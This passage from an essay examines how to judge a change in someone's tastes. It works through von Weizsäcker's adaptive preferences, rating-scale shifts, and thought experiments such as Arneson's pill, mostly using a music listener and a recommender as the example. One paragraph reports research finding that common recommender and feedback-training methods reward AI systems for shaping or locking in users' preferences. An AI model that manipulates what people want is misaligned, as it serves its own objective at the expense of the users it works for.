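*The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2005) describes the opposite pattern, which it calls anti-adaptive, where getting used to something makes a person value it less compared with the alternatives. Suppose that a month in Berlin makes someone long for Paris, and a month in Paris makes her long for Berlin. If she goes from Berlin to Paris and back, she can prefer each move when she makes it, yet she ends up where she began. The person who will want to be single if she marries, and married if she stays single, has the same problem.

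Even tastes that satisfy the condition can produce a circle if there are only a few separate options. Von Weizsäcker gives an example with three:

| What she is used to | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A | B, A, C |
| B | C, B, A |
| C | A, C, B |

Someone used to A prefers B and moves to it. Once used to B, she still prefers it to A, as the condition requires, but she now likes C even more. Once used to C, she prefers A to C. Each step is an improvement, and each pair of options satisfies the condition, but three steps take her back to A.

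His first theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, if tastes are adaptive in his sense, no improvement sequence returns to its start. Preferences must be continuous, so that a tiny change in the goods or in her tastes doesn't reverse a definite preference, and more of everything must be better. The remaining assumptions restrict how different tastes can fit together. Roughly, a line joining goods she likes equally under one set of tastes can cross such a line from another set at most once. If there are more than two goods, then whenever a sequence goes from x to z by way of y, some mixture of x and z must be able to replace y.

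He also gives a much shorter proof for a special case, which assumes that satisfaction has a measurable amount and that people get the most from any goods when their tastes have adapted to those goods. Write θ(x) for the tastes that a person forms by consuming x for a long time. Then along an improvement sequence x0, x1, x2 and so on:

S(x0, θ(x0)) < S(x1, θ(x0)) ≤ S(x1, θ(x1)) < S(x2, θ(x1)) ≤ …

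Each "<" holds because she prefers the new goods at the time. Each "≤" holds because adapting to goods never makes them less satisfying. Satisfaction therefore always rises, so she can't return to where she began. But each "≤" compares the same goods under two sets of tastes, so the short proof assumes that every change of tastes passes a same-goods test. The longer proofs don't need that assumption, but they do need the restrictions on how tastes fit together.

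Conversely, the second theorem assumes that no improvement sequence returns to its start, and that what a person ends up buying on a given budget doesn't depend on her initial tastes. It follows that her tastes are adaptive in von Weizsäcker's sense. It also follows that there is a single ranking V of goods, which stays the same as her tastes change, such that V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when some improvement sequence leads from x to y. Economists could use V much as they use fixed preferences.

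### No route from albums to tracks

The listener's figures fit the condition. At her old tastes she prefers albums to tracks, and at her new tastes she prefers tracks to albums, so neither switch is an improvement if she makes it in one jump. Switching gradually doesn't help either, under two assumptions. Suppose again that satisfaction with a mixture is the average of satisfaction with its parts, and that her scores shift evenly from the old figures to the new as her tastes change. When she is a fraction r of the way to her new tastes, tracks satisfy her by 6r − 2 points more than albums. Until r reaches one-third she would rather have fewer tracks, so the early steps are not improvements. A gradual return also fails, because someone who starts with the new tastes doesn't want more albums until she is two-thirds of the way back to the old ones.

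The second theorem doesn't help her either. If albums and tracks cost the same, a person who starts with the old tastes will keep buying albums and a person who starts with the new ones will keep buying tracks, so what she settles on depends on the tastes she started with. Von Weizsäcker acknowledges that in such cases she may well settle on the best option nearby but not the best overall. He leaves many of the resulting welfare questions for later work.

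A service could try to create a route with an introductory discount. Suppose the discount adds 3 points to the tracks' score whatever her tastes. By her old tastes, discounted tracks then score 7 and albums score 6, so she switches willingly. By her new tastes, the discounted tracks score 10. If the service then ends the discount, their score falls to 7. She still prefers them to albums, which now score 3, but this last step is not an improvement. The manoeuvre therefore doesn't pass the theory's test merely because she took the offer and stayed, which is a point in the theory's favour.

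Elsewhere, von Weizsäcker is more favorable to such changes in taste, and considers it a strength of markets that entrepreneurs can introduce products most people would reject at first but approve of once their preferences have changed. Our music service fits that description fairly well. If the listener's approval of the tracks is enough to make them an improvement, her new tastes are the judge after all.

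### Vanberg's objections

Von Weizsäcker adds the Improvement Axiom so that he can treat the end of an improvement sequence as better than its beginning. Under this axiom, people who expect improvement sequences not to lead back to the start would choose one over staying where they are, even though they know their tastes will change along the way. He considers this a weak assumption that everyday life supports.

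Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, finds the axiom plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano but much less so for alcohol or tobacco. Smoking makes people want to smoke, so smokers' tastes fit the adaptive condition quite well, but few people would choose the whole path in advance.

Some invented figures show how this can happen:

| | Before the habit | After the habit |
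|---|---|---|
| Not smoking | 6 | 1 |
| Smoking | 7 | 4 |

Smoking is better than not smoking both by her tastes before the habit (7 against 6) and by her tastes after it (4 against 1). But her satisfaction falls from 6 to 4, because her new tastes give her less satisfaction whether she smokes or not. Neither same-tastes comparison counts that loss. The "≤" in the short proof fails here as well, because adapting to smoking lowers her satisfaction with it from 7 to 4.

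Vanberg also worries about coercion. If V ranks z above x, an economist might conclude that z is better for someone even though she would refuse to jump from x to z, and recommend forcing her, as parents force a child to practise the piano. Von Weizsäcker says he values freedom of choice for its own sake, so it would be unfair to attribute that recommendation to him. But Vanberg replies that if a choice is legitimate simply because it is the person's own, nobody needs a single correct ranking of her options, and it doesn't matter whether her tastes are adaptive.

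This seems right about laws and prohibitions. But someone deciding whether to subscribe to a music service may want to know whether it will be good for her, and respecting her freedom doesn't answer that question.

Tastes may also not behave as the theorems require. Von Weizsäcker cites studies of consumer demand in which people who bought more of a good in the past want more of it now. Vanberg accepts that much human behaviour looks like this, but rejects the further argument that people must have adaptive tastes because their behaviour is fairly predictable, since other kinds of taste could be predictable too. The Deezer listeners who lost interest in songs after a few plays look more anti-adaptive than adaptive, at least song by song, although some of them may only have wanted a break.

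### Requiring both sets of tastes to approve

A cautious person might count a change of goods as an improvement only if it is no worse by either the old tastes or the new ones, and better by at least one of them. In symbols, S(x1, θ0) must be at least S(x0, θ0), and S(x1, θ1) must be at least S(x0, θ1), with at least one strictly greater. The rule treats a person's earlier and later selves much as economists treat two people when they approve only of changes that harm neither. It uses each set of tastes only to rank goods, so it doesn't need a common scale for comparing the two sets.

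The rule doesn't determine whether the tracks or the albums are better for the listener, because the tracks rate lower than the albums by her old tastes (4 to 6) and higher by her new ones (7 to 3). For the same reason, it doesn't imply that she should go back to the albums. The result would be the same if the gaps were ten times as large.

The rule does better with the coffee drinker. She pays more after the campaign and is worse off by both her old tastes and her new ones, so by this rule the new price and quantity are worse for her. But this judges only the purchase, and anyone who sides with Fisher and McGowan will still want to count the 8 points by which the original coffee has become more enjoyable.

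If tastes are adaptive in von Weizsäcker's sense, anyone who strictly prefers the new goods by her old tastes will also prefer them by her new ones. In that case, requiring her to prefer them by her new tastes as well adds nothing. Apart from ties, the old tastes alone determine the result, which can rule out changes that few people would regret. Before her lessons, the music pupil would have refused to swap pop for quartets. Afterwards she is glad to swap, but the swap doesn't count as an improvement under the rule. Adding quartets while keeping her pop songs would count, assuming that she didn't mind having the quartets.

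The smoking example is a bigger problem for the rule, because the new goods are better by both sets of tastes and the person still ends up less satisfied. Passing the rule is therefore not enough to show that someone is better off overall, since it leaves out what the change did to the tastes themselves. Anyone who relies on the rule should also use a same-goods test.

People who train AI systems also have to choose a judge, even if they do so by default. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines which preferences a system should serve when a person's preferences change over time and the system can influence them. One of its examples is a user whose earlier self would be horrified by what she has come to want. The paper argues that common ways of training recommenders and of learning from human ratings most closely match objectives that reward a system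 for influencing what people want or for locking it in. Giving the earlier self a veto would remove some of that incentive, but it would also block the music teacher.

### Philosophers who compare the lives directly

Philosophers who write about prudence have been more willing to compare across tastes. Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* takes a diagonal approach, judging each option by the tastes the person would have under it. For the listener, this approach favours the tracks. The would-be smoker should not start, because not smoking scores 6 and smoking scores 4. That seems the right answer for the smoker, and the rule of double approval misses it.

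Judging by the new tastes is less obviously right for the listener. A system could do very well on this comparison by changing her tastes until almost anything delighted her, no matter how much her earlier self would have objected.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew argues that a person should decide by weighing together the values of her past, present and future selves. For the listener, this works out much like the weighting of worldviews in the model of Bernheim and colleagues. She could give her old love of albums some weight without letting it overrule everything else, though she would still have to decide how much.

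Both philosophers can give the listener an answer where double approval cannot, but only if her scores before and after the change are on the same scale.

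## Can satisfaction be compared before and after a change of tastes?

Nothing that the listener chooses can show whether her old and new scores are on the same scale. She used to rank albums above tracks, and now she ranks tracks above albums. Any numbers in the right order describe a ranking equally well, so someone could add 4 to both of her new scores, or subtract 4 from both, without misdescribing her new preferences:

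| | Old tastes | New tastes | New tastes, plus 4 | New tastes, minus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albums | 6 | 3 | 7 | −1 |
| Tracks | 4 | 7 | 11 | 3 |

With 4 added, her new tastes give her more satisfaction than her old ones whatever she plays, so they pass even the strong form of the same-goods test. With 4 subtracted, they give her less whatever she plays. Neither change affects the same-tastes test, because albums still score higher than tracks in the first column and lower in the other three.

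Ordinal numbers record only an order. Cardinal numbers also record the relative sizes of gaps in satisfaction, and economists often get them from gambles. Suppose that, with her old tastes, the listener didn't mind whether she got an evening of string quartets or a coin toss between albums and tracks. On the standard theory, quartets then score 5, halfway between the 6 and the 4. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* similarly asks people to gamble between life situations and to rate those situations from 0 to 10.

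But choices between gambles don't fix where a scale starts or how big its units are. If someone adds 4 to every new score, or doubles them all, the scores will fit the listener's choices between gambles just as well. So even perfect cardinal scores for each set of tastes are not enough for the same-goods test.

The interaction term requires less comparability between the old and new scores. Adding 4 to the new scores leaves it at 6 because the 4s cancel, but doubling the new scores raises it to 10. It is positive for the listener on any scale because she switched from preferring albums to preferring tracks.

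### Putting both sets of tastes on one scale

The most direct remedy is to find a quantity that both columns measure, and pleasure is the obvious candidate. If S is the amount of pleasure the listener gets from an evening of music, comparing her scores is like comparing the pain of two headaches a year apart. Such comparisons are hard to make precisely, but few people think they are meaningless.

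The main objection is that there is more to satisfaction than pleasure. Before her tastes changed, the listener may have valued a harrowing album that she didn't exactly enjoy, and her pleasure score for that evening would be low. People can also want what they don't enjoy, as addicts do when they crave a drug that no longer pleases them. Someone who thinks a good life consists in getting what one wants could accept every pleasure score as accurate and still deny that the scores measure satisfaction.

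Another approach is to normalise the scores, which means stretching or shifting each set until the two sets match in some respect. Normalising by range gives the worst good a 0 and the best good a 10 under each set of tastes. The smoker in the earlier example scored not smoking 6 and smoking 7 before the habit, and 1 and 4 afterwards. Both pairs become 0 and 10, which hides her loss. The method also creates a false loss for the music pupil, whose score for pop drops from 10 to 0 because quartets have overtaken it, although she enjoys pop just as much as before her lessons.

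Normalising by variance gives the goods an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under each set of tastes. The result depends less on the best and worst goods, but also on what is in the catalogue. If the catalogue has as many albums as tracks, the listener's taste effect is +2 for tracks and −2 for albums. If 90% of the items are tracks, the effect is +0.67 for tracks and −6 for albums.

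A deeper problem with this method is that any gain on some goods has to come with a loss on others, because the average score is 0 under both sets of tastes. A change of tastes could pass the strong form of the test for the whole catalogue only if it left every score unchanged. The method therefore rules out in advance that a teacher could help someone enjoy music more in general. Normalising makes more sense as a way to give a person's earlier and later selves an equal say in a decision, which doesn't require knowing which of them is better satisfied.

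The remaining option is to ask someone who has held both sets of tastes. John Stuart Mill similarly relied on people who had experienced two pleasures to judge which was better. The listener qualifies, and she might say that she gets more from the tracks than she ever got from albums.

However, she is judging with her new tastes and has to recall her old ones. Someone who moved from tracks to albums might say the reverse. It would therefore help to ask people who had changed in each direction. If both groups said that the same tastes had satisfied them better, that would be some evidence that those tastes had. If everyone favoured their current tastes, their answers would show little except what those tastes were.

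### When the rating scale shifts

Even if there is a real amount of enjoyment to compare, a tester would usually have to learn it from ratings, which also depend on how people use the scale. Someone who hears a lot of superb music may start to reserve her 9s for masterpieces. Her rating of an old favourite could then fall from 8 to 7, although she enjoys it as much as ever.

Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales*, point out that researchers who analyse life satisfaction statistically normally assume that people use the scale in a linear way, that different people's answers are comparable, and that one person's answers are comparable over time. The same-goods test relies on a person's answers staying comparable through a change of tastes, but such a change seems likely to make them less comparable.

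Health researchers have studied this problem for more than 25 years, because patients' standards can change as they fall ill or recover. They call the effect response shift. *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods* (Sprangers, Sawatzky and colleagues, 2023) defines it roughly as the part of a change in scores that comes from a change in what a person's evaluation means. The paper extends the idea beyond people's judgements of themselves to other subjective judgements, including those of art.

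Response shift can happen in several ways. In recalibration, people's standards change, as with the 9s. In reprioritisation, they change how much weight they give to different aspects of what they are rating, and in reconceptualisation, they change their idea of what it includes.

For the same-goods test, only recalibration is clearly an error to remove. Suppose the listener now cares less about how an album develops over forty minutes and more about whether it is good to cook to. A health researcher might count this as reprioritisation and adjust the listener's scores for it. But this shift is also a large part of the change in her tastes, so the adjustment could remove the effect the test is meant to measure.

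### Re-rating the past

A common way to look for recalibration is the then-test, in which people go back and rate their earlier state again. Suppose that another listener rates an album 7, uses a recommender for a year and rates the album 7 again. She then thinks back to how much she enjoyed it a year ago and gives that a 5. A researcher would calculate:

Unadjusted change = 7 − 7 = 0

Adjusted change = 7 − 5 = +2

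Apparent recalibration = 2 − 0 = 2

Perhaps she has become a harsher rater. She would now give a 5 to the enjoyment she used to rate a 7, so her present 7 stands for more enjoyment than her old one, and her new tastes pass the same-goods test for this album. Or perhaps she uses the scale as she always did but misremembers. She may believe that her ear has improved over the year and infer that she must have enjoyed the album less before. In that case her enjoyment hasn't changed. Sprangers and colleagues list such beliefs, which they call implicit theories of change, among the rival explanations for then-test results, along with social desirability and people's wish to justify their effort.

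Descriptions she wrote at the time would help tell these readings apart, because they don't depend on the 10-point scale. If her attention wandered through half the album a year ago and hardly wanders now, she probably does enjoy it more. A comparison group would help too. If people who never used the recommender also remember their earlier enjoyment as two points lower than they rated it, faulty memory becomes the more likely explanation. Asking her which number she gave a year ago may not help much, because, as Sprangers and colleagues point out, someone with new standards may not be able to recall a rating she gave under the old ones.

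People's memory of how they were can differ a lot from how they rated themselves at the time. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Marmura, Getgood and Bryant, 2026) followed 171 patients who had surgery to rebuild a knee ligament. Patients generally remembered their knees as worse than they had rated them before surgery, by an average of 3 to 18 points out of 100 depending on the measure. The gap was largest for symptoms such as stiffness and swelling. Two years after surgery, the average symptom score had improved by about 17 points from the original ratings and by about 34 points from the remembered ones.

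Marmura and colleagues acknowledge that these gaps probably combine changed standards with some recall error, and that there is no valid way to separate the two. Their earlier interview study offers some evidence that recall error is not the whole explanation. When they showed patients their original scores and asked about the differences, the patients mostly talked about how their frame of reference had changed and did not defer to the original scores. But people asked to explain a discrepancy often find a reason, whether or not it is the right one.

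*Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 qualitative or mixed-methods studies, found that patients recalibrated their standards partly by comparing themselves with their own earlier health or with people who were more ill. Ten of the studies also raised rival explanations, such as recall bias, but these did not rule out response shift. Similar shifts seem plausible in music, because a recommender changes what a listener compares each album with.

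In *Response shift in hearing related quality of life after cochlear implantation*, patients switched off their hearing implants to help them remember how they had been before surgery, then rated that earlier state. But they may have rated the temporary silence instead of their memories. A music researcher can't use this method, because listeners can't switch off their new tastes.

### How much does the method matter?

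How often researchers detect a response shift depends heavily on the method they use. Sawatzky, Verdam and colleagues (2024), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, analysed 171 studies. The estimated probability of detecting a shift was 0.50 with regression methods, 0.30 with the then-test and 0.14 with latent-variable models, which test for changes in how people's answers to different questions relate to each other. The effects whose size they could calculate averaged 0.30 standard deviations, which is small to moderate, and most came from then-tests.

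The choice of method also affects what researchers conclude. *Impact of response shift on change in patient-reported outcomes* (Verdam, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) found that adjusting for response shift changed at least one conclusion in 56 of 71 then-test studies (79%), but in only 5 of 17 studies that used structural equation models (29%). In one then-test study of adolescents, the adjustment turned an apparent decline in mood into an improvement. Adjustment changed a decision, such as whether a treatment was worth its cost, in only 7 of 89 studies, but few studies looked at decisions.

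Sawatzky and colleagues suggest that then-test studies may produce more false positives than latent-variable studies because they usually test each outcome separately. Recall error could explain some of the difference too. Either way, a then-test alone is weak evidence that a recommender has improved someone's tastes.

Even so, a tester can at least say how large a shift in a person's scale would overturn a result. The first listener's score for albums fell from 6 to 3. The conclusion that she enjoys albums less would reverse only if a 3 on her present scale meant more enjoyment than a 6 on her old one, which would take a shift of more than 3 points out of 10. The largest average gap in the knee study was equivalent to about 1.8 points, though the shift may be different for music, and some people shift much more than average.

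### Vignettes and remembered changes

Anchoring vignettes do not rely on memory. They are short descriptions of imaginary people, which respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults*, for example, used four vignettes with a five-point health scale, so that each vignette could fall between two answers.

A vignette for the listener who remembers her old 7 as a 5 might describe Maria, who puts on some music after dinner and loses track of time, but checks her phone twice. Suppose the listener rated Maria's enjoyment 7 a year ago and rates it 5 now, but rated her own enjoyment of the album 7 both times. This suggests that she has become a harsher rater and enjoys the album more than she did. If she instead still gives Maria a 7, she has probably misremembered her own enjoyment.

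This works only under two assumptions. Response consistency means she rates Maria by the same standards she applies to herself. Vignette equivalence means the description represents the same level of enjoyment each time she reads it. *Reporting heterogeneity in the associations between personality and health problems* notes that people who have had a health problem may rate a vignette about it differently from people who haven't. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) says that the method's assumptions often fail and that vignettes are complex and take up survey time. The study tested pictures as an alternative to text.

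A change of tastes could easily break vignette equivalence. If the vignette mentions that Maria is playing a forty-minute album, a listener who now finds albums slow may imagine a duller evening than she would have before. A vignette that describes Maria's experience without mentioning the music is therefore safer. Even then, Sprangers and colleagues warn that no existing quantitative method can firmly attribute a result to a change in what people's ratings mean. They recommend interviewing at least some respondents about how they reached their answers.

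Surveys can also ask people whether they have become more or less satisfied. If someone's rating stays at 7 but she says she is more satisfied than last year, she may be using the scale differently. Kaiser (2021), in *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, used memories of past life satisfaction to estimate and correct for such shifts in British survey data. Circumstances that affected people's satisfaction typically moved their use of the scale in the same direction. Unemployment and widowhood seemed to affect scale use particularly strongly.

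The correction works only if people remember their past satisfaction accurately. The economist Prati examined a British survey that asked more than 27,000 people over 12 years whether their satisfaction had risen, fallen or stayed the same since the year before. Their answers often contradicted the ratings they had given each year. Features of the rating scale could not explain all of the contradictions, and there were signs of biased recall. For instance, a listener who is enjoying herself now might remember last year as worse than it was, and using that memory to correct her ratings would replace one error with another.

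### Changing the buttons changed the ratings

Ratings can also change because the interface that collects them changes. The music discovery app Piki plays 30-second clips and doesn't move on until the user chooses dislike, like or super-like. Users can earn small payments for rating, which gives some of them a reason to tap quickly. In February 2021, Piki added timers that unlocked the dislike button after 3 seconds, the like button after 6 and the super-like button after 12.

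*Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems* (Shahout, Peisakhovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared the six months before this change with the six months after it. The share of users who liked every song fell from about 10% to about 3%, and dislikes became more common. The comparison wasn't randomised, and the users weren't all the same people. There were 396 users in the earlier data and 1,071 in the later data.

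A randomised trial on the same app gives firmer evidence. It unlocked the like button after 3, 6 or 9 seconds and left the other two timers unchanged. A longer wait led to fewer likes and more super-likes, presumably because someone who had already waited 9 seconds needed only 3 more to give a super-like. Differences in taste are unlikely to explain this, since users were assigned to the groups at random. The trial doesn't isolate scale use, because people who waited longer also heard more of each clip, which may have affected how much they enjoyed it. Still, the longest wait would seem to have pleased users most if only super-likes were counted, and least if only likes were.

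Comparing each user with her own past doesn't avoid the problem. Shahout and colleagues found that users' average ratings in one month were less closely related to their averages in the next when the timers were introduced between those months. If a service redesigned its buttons in the same year that a listener's tastes changed, her ratings before and after would not be comparable, even if her memory were perfect and her standards had stayed the same.

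Comparing groups at the same time solves part of this problem. Marmura and colleagues recommend that surgical studies compare final scores between treatment groups, adjusted for starting scores, instead of relying on each patient's change. Similarly, a music researcher could give a recommender to a random half of a group of listeners and have everyone rate the same albums on the same screen a year later. Anything that shifted both halves' ratings equally would cancel out. But if the recommender changed how people rate, for instance by showing predicted ratings that pulled their own ratings towards them, it would affect only one half's ratings, and the researcher could mistake the difference for a change in enjoyment.

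## Is a person who enjoys the same things more better off?

Even a perfect measure of satisfaction would leave a gap in the case for a change of tastes. If the same music satisfies someone more than it used to, it takes a few more steps to conclude that she is better off:

1. She receives the same goods, x, under either set of tastes.
2. Those goods satisfy her new tastes more than her old ones: S(x, θ1) > S(x, θ0).
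3. Someone who becomes more satisfied with what she has is better off, as long as nothing else that matters to her wellbeing gets worse.
4. Nothing else that matters to her wellbeing has got worse.
5. So she is better off with her new tastes.

The same-goods test can establish only the first two steps. The third depends on what wellbeing is, and the fourth on the rest of her life, including relationships and opportunities left out of the basket.

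### Giving up on what is out of reach

A young woman wants to be a doctor, but the medical schools in her country don't admit women. She runs her parents' household instead and is miserable. Ten years later she has stopped wanting to practise medicine and rather likes her life. Her scores might look like this:

| | Old tastes | New tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Running the household | 3 | 6 |
| Practising medicine | 9 | 5 |

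She is more satisfied than before with the life she actually has, so her new tastes pass the weak form of the test. They are adaptive preferences in the philosophers' sense, which is narrower than von Weizsäcker's. Jon Elster compared such changes to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum worried that people who have lived with poverty or subordination for a long time may learn to want little, and that a government that goes by their satisfaction may then underestimate what they need.

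The strong form detects the problem if the set includes medicine, because her satisfaction with medicine has fallen from 9 to 5. But a set limited to goods she can get or is likely to come across would leave medicine out. When the complaint is that someone has too few options, the set should also include goods that others have denied her.

Adaptation doesn't always make the forbidden thing less attractive. She might have come to like the household while her satisfaction with medicine would still be 9. Her new tastes would then pass the strong form too, and her new fondness is hard to object to in itself. She may still be worse off later, because a contented person is less likely to apply to a school abroad or campaign for admission at home. The test misses that loss because it holds the goods fixed, so step 4 of the argument can fail even when her tastes pass.

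In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke describes a change that looks similar but seems fine. A teenager longs to be a pop star, but her voice is terrible and lessons won't help. Her parents might encourage an interest in painting or sport, or introduce her to punk. If she comes to love painting instead, she too has stopped wanting what she couldn't have.

*Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (Dorsey, 2018) argues that if typical adaptive preferences are problematic, it can't be because they are adaptive. The contrast between the singer and the doctor supports this. The doctor's case seems wrong because the schools excluded her, or because she missed a career that would have been good for her. Both would still be true if she had never thought of medicine.

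Eftekhari's *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) disagrees, arguing that some of these preferences involve a distinctive error, in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind the new preference. Donald Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many are fully rational, and uses the person's own appraisal of her preferences to separate the good from the bad. Eftekhari may well be right about how some people reason, but bad reasoning can still lead someone to a life that suits her. Dorsey's view seems the better guide on wellbeing. A tester who learns that the listener gave up albums only after the service withdrew them has good reason to look harder at the change, but hasn't yet shown that it was bad for the listener.

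### Arneson's pill

In 2006 the philosopher Richard Arneson imagined himself married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would erase those desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. It would also increase the satisfaction of his desires over his lifetime, presumably because the new ones are easier to satisfy. Some invented scores show how the test would treat it:

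| | Before the pill | After the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Sam, friends and philosophy | 8 | 2 |
| Sermons, easy work and television | 3 | 10 |

With the second life held fixed, his new tastes pass the test by 7 points. His overall satisfaction would also rise from 8 to 10, because he would change his life to suit his new tastes. Many people would still refuse the pill, even knowing how pleasant the television would be.

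This pill fails the strong form, because Arneson would no longer care much for Sam. A subtler pill could pass it. Suppose it raised his satisfaction with both lives, life with Sam to 9 and the other life to 10. He would enjoy life with Sam more than he does now, but he would still leave. In a passage that Zinke quotes, John Rawls described such people as ready "to abandon attachments and loyalties" for a life with more satisfaction. The subtler pill removes Arneson's loyalty to Sam in particular, a loss that a satisfaction score doesn't measure.

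Hindsight doesn't help much in judging whether the pill would make Arneson better off, because he would approve of whichever tastes he had at the time. A defender of the pill can say that the refusal is only an attachment to whatever one happens to have, and that once Arneson had taken it, he wouldn't want to go back. He wouldn't, but if someone then slipped him a second pill that restored his old desires, he would probably look back on the first as a disaster.

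*Change Your Desires to Fit the World or Change the World* discusses Dale Dorsey's example of a milder pill. Faith is an air force pilot who could become an astronaut, as she has long wanted, or take a pill that would make her prefer to stay a pilot. Either way, she would spend many years doing what she wants. According to a view called Scoreism, what she has reason to choose depends on how much welfare each outcome gives her. If the two outcomes give her equal welfare, she has as much reason to take the pill as to go to space. Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be imprudent.

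A theory that goes back to Henry Sidgwick avoids the tie by defining a person's future good as what she would want now if she accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of all her options. Faith currently wants to be an astronaut, so becoming one is better for her unless foresight would change her mind. The theory also implies that the listener would probably have done better to keep her albums two years ago. But it uses only a person's present desires to evaluate decades that she will live through with other desires.

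### A craving with a guaranteed supply

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes a case in which almost nothing changes except that a woman gains a new desire and satisfies it. Someone injects her with an addictive drug, and from then on she wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful at first, but it becomes very painful if she has to wait more than an hour. She will always have ample supplies of the drug. The injections are also neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of her life goes on as before.

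To make this a same-goods test, put the syringes by her bed whether or not she is addicted. They are useless to her old tastes, and they satisfy the strongest desire she has under the new ones. Suppose her desires used to have a total strength of 8, of which she satisfied 6, including a desire of strength 1 not to be an addict. The drug adds a desire of strength 10, which she satisfies, and turns the desire not to be an addict into an unsatisfied desire to be cured:

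| | Before the drug | After the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of satisfied desires | 6 | 15 |
| Strength of unsatisfied desires | 2 | 3 |
| Satisfied share | 75% | 83% |

The drug has made her much better off by the tests in the first and third rows. Parfit took this as a reason against theories that add up satisfied desires. He thought a desire theory does better if it counts only preferences about one's life as a whole. Such a theory can count the drug as bad for her, because she would rather have a life without the addiction. But it doesn't help with a pill that also changes what someone wants from life as a whole.

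Another remedy is to use the second row and count only unsatisfied desires. The addict is then slightly worse off, which seems right. But the music pupil from the earlier example would gain nothing by coming to love quartets, since satisfying a new desire adds nothing, and the would-be doctor would gain just by giving up the ambition.

Zinke's "preference adjustment machine" is the limiting case of the first row. It deletes every unsatisfied preference and creates extremely strong preferences for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, everyone attached to the machine cares passionately that it is even. The machine makes them almost as satisfied with the world as they could be, without changing anything outside their heads.

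Zinke argues that people's wish to keep their preferences doesn't count against the machine, because the machine can change that wish first. She then considers a rule that we should satisfy the preferences people actually have and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. This rule fits the case of the teenage singer and keeps everyone off the machine. But Zinke doubts that anyone who values only satisfied preferences can justify it, since the obvious reasons for it concern autonomy, or being the author of one's own preferences.

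Like the addict, the pupil acquired a desire she could then satisfy. If the lessons benefited her but the drug does not benefit the addict, her benefit must come from something else, such as the pleasure she takes in the quartets or what she now understands about them.

### When training lowers satisfaction

A change of tastes can also fail the test and still seem worth having. Imagine a man who trains his ear until he notices every lapse in tuning and every clumsy phrase. Ordinary recordings used to score 6 for him and now score 4, while excellent ones have risen from 7 to 9. If a tenth of what he hears is excellent, his average falls from 6.1 to 4.5. Excellent recordings would have to make up half of his listening for his old and new tastes to give the same average.

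He may still be glad of the training and refuse to have his old ear back. Perhaps he is only justifying the effort, or enjoys being a connoisseur. But he can also now hear what the players are doing, and it is reasonable to think that this is worth some lost enjoyment, though it is harder to say how much. If he could no longer bear to hear his children sing, he might wish he had stopped training earlier.

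In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes a more serious case. She met women in Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water, but who apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme raised their expectations. They then became much more discontented and began to demand better services. Their new standards fail the same-goods test, which holds the water supply fixed.

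Part of what changed was their beliefs, since they had not previously thought of themselves as malnourished. But they also seem to have become less willing to put up with such conditions, and it would be perverse to count that as a harm. Their new standards gave them a reason to seek better conditions, whereas the would-be doctor's contentment may have kept her at home.

### How the accounts of wellbeing judge these cases

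Preference accounts give different answers in these cases, depending on whether they add up all of a person's desires or give priority to what she wanted before the change. In the table, the trained listener still hears mostly ordinary recordings.

| | Experience account | Preference account: all desires | Preference account: earlier desires | Objective account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The would-be doctor stops wanting medicine | Better | Better | No better | Little or no better |
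| Arneson takes the pill | Better | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Parfit's addict | No change | Better | Worse | No better |
| The trained listener | Worse | Worse | Better if he wanted the training | Better in understanding, worse in pleasure |

If S measures the satisfaction of desires, the same-goods test agrees with the second column in every row. Anyone who uses that test to measure wellbeing has therefore more or less accepted the second column, including its result for the addict. If S measures pleasure, the test agrees with the first column, and the drug no longer passes, though the pill still does.

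Someone who holds an experience account can accept that. On this view, the pill horrifies us because we imagine watching television with our present tastes, whereas Arneson would watch it with his new ones and miss nothing. The position is consistent, and it is less callous than it sounds, because it also explains why the teenage singer is better off painting. But it requires Arneson to treat his love for Sam as replaceable by any equally pleasant interest, and people who refuse the pill deny that it is.

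On an objective account, whether the pill makes Arneson better off depends on what replaces his old attachments. If it gave him a passion for reading about science, someone who holds this account would have to weigh the knowledge he gained against the loss of his marriage and friendships. So some of the distaste for the original pill may be distaste for sermons and television.

### Counting only existing preferences

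People who reject both the pill and the drug may be drawn to the simpler principle that satisfying people's preferences is good, but creating preferences in order to satisfy them is not. This resembles a view in population ethics that Jan Narveson described as being in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On this principle, Arneson's future enjoyment of television has no weight against his present love for Sam.

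The principle doesn't rule out every change of tastes. Plenty of people would like to lose a phobia or a hopeless longing, and helping them satisfies a preference they already have. But it is hard to decide which preferences count as existing. If only today's count, a young man has no reason to save for the comforts he is certain to want at seventy. Counting the preferences he will have whatever he decides gives him a reason to save, and still excludes preferences the pill creates. But it also excludes the pupil's love of quartets, which exists only if she takes the lessons.

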